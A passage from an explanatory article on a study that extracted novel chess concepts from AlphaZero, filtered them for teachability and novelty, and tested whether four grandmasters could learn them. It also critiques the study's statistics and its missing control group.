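Many of the extracted concepts were useless, familiar or specific to one position. Schut and colleagues looked for the useful ones by testing whether an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero could learn each concept.

For each concept, the researchers collected more positions in which the same weights separated the best line from a worse one. The student was the latest checkpoint whose preferred move matched the fully trained network's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions, adjusting its move probabilities towards those of the fully trained network, and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

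Students trained on concept positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of concept positions, a student did as well on the test as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play. This is good evidence that the selected positions teach something useful. But the students trained on them also did better on random positions than the other group did, so part of the benefit was general.

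The second filter measured novelty. The researchers extracted the main patterns of activation in human games and in AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild each concept's weights from each set:

novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero's patterns

The second filter kept a concept only if the difference was positive for every number of patterns tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

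"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's patterns had an advantage in rebuilding them. The comparison is also with games people have played, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely use could pass the filter.

One of the resulting puzzles gives an example of such a concept. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas White would be losing without the advance.

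Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but AlphaZero combines them in a surprising way. Schut and colleagues say that they cannot easily name these concepts without oversimplifying them, and that it is not always clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. People therefore still have to interpret the weights and examples that the method supplies.

### Teaching four grandmasters

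The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to, and each grandmaster got different concepts.

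| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the fourth gained only one correct answer, and a single answer changes most of these scores by about eight percentage points. Across the 13 concepts, eight scores rose, three stayed the same and two fell.

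Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. If eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, all in whole puzzles and adding up to a net gain of 11, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the published figures would provide.

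The study also had no control group. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, as the comparison students did, before taking the same final test. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set could well have been slightly easier. The grandmasters may also have learned a general lesson, such as to look for quiet or unnatural moves when the answer comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely for players at this level, who routinely look for hidden ideas. They call the study a proof of concept.
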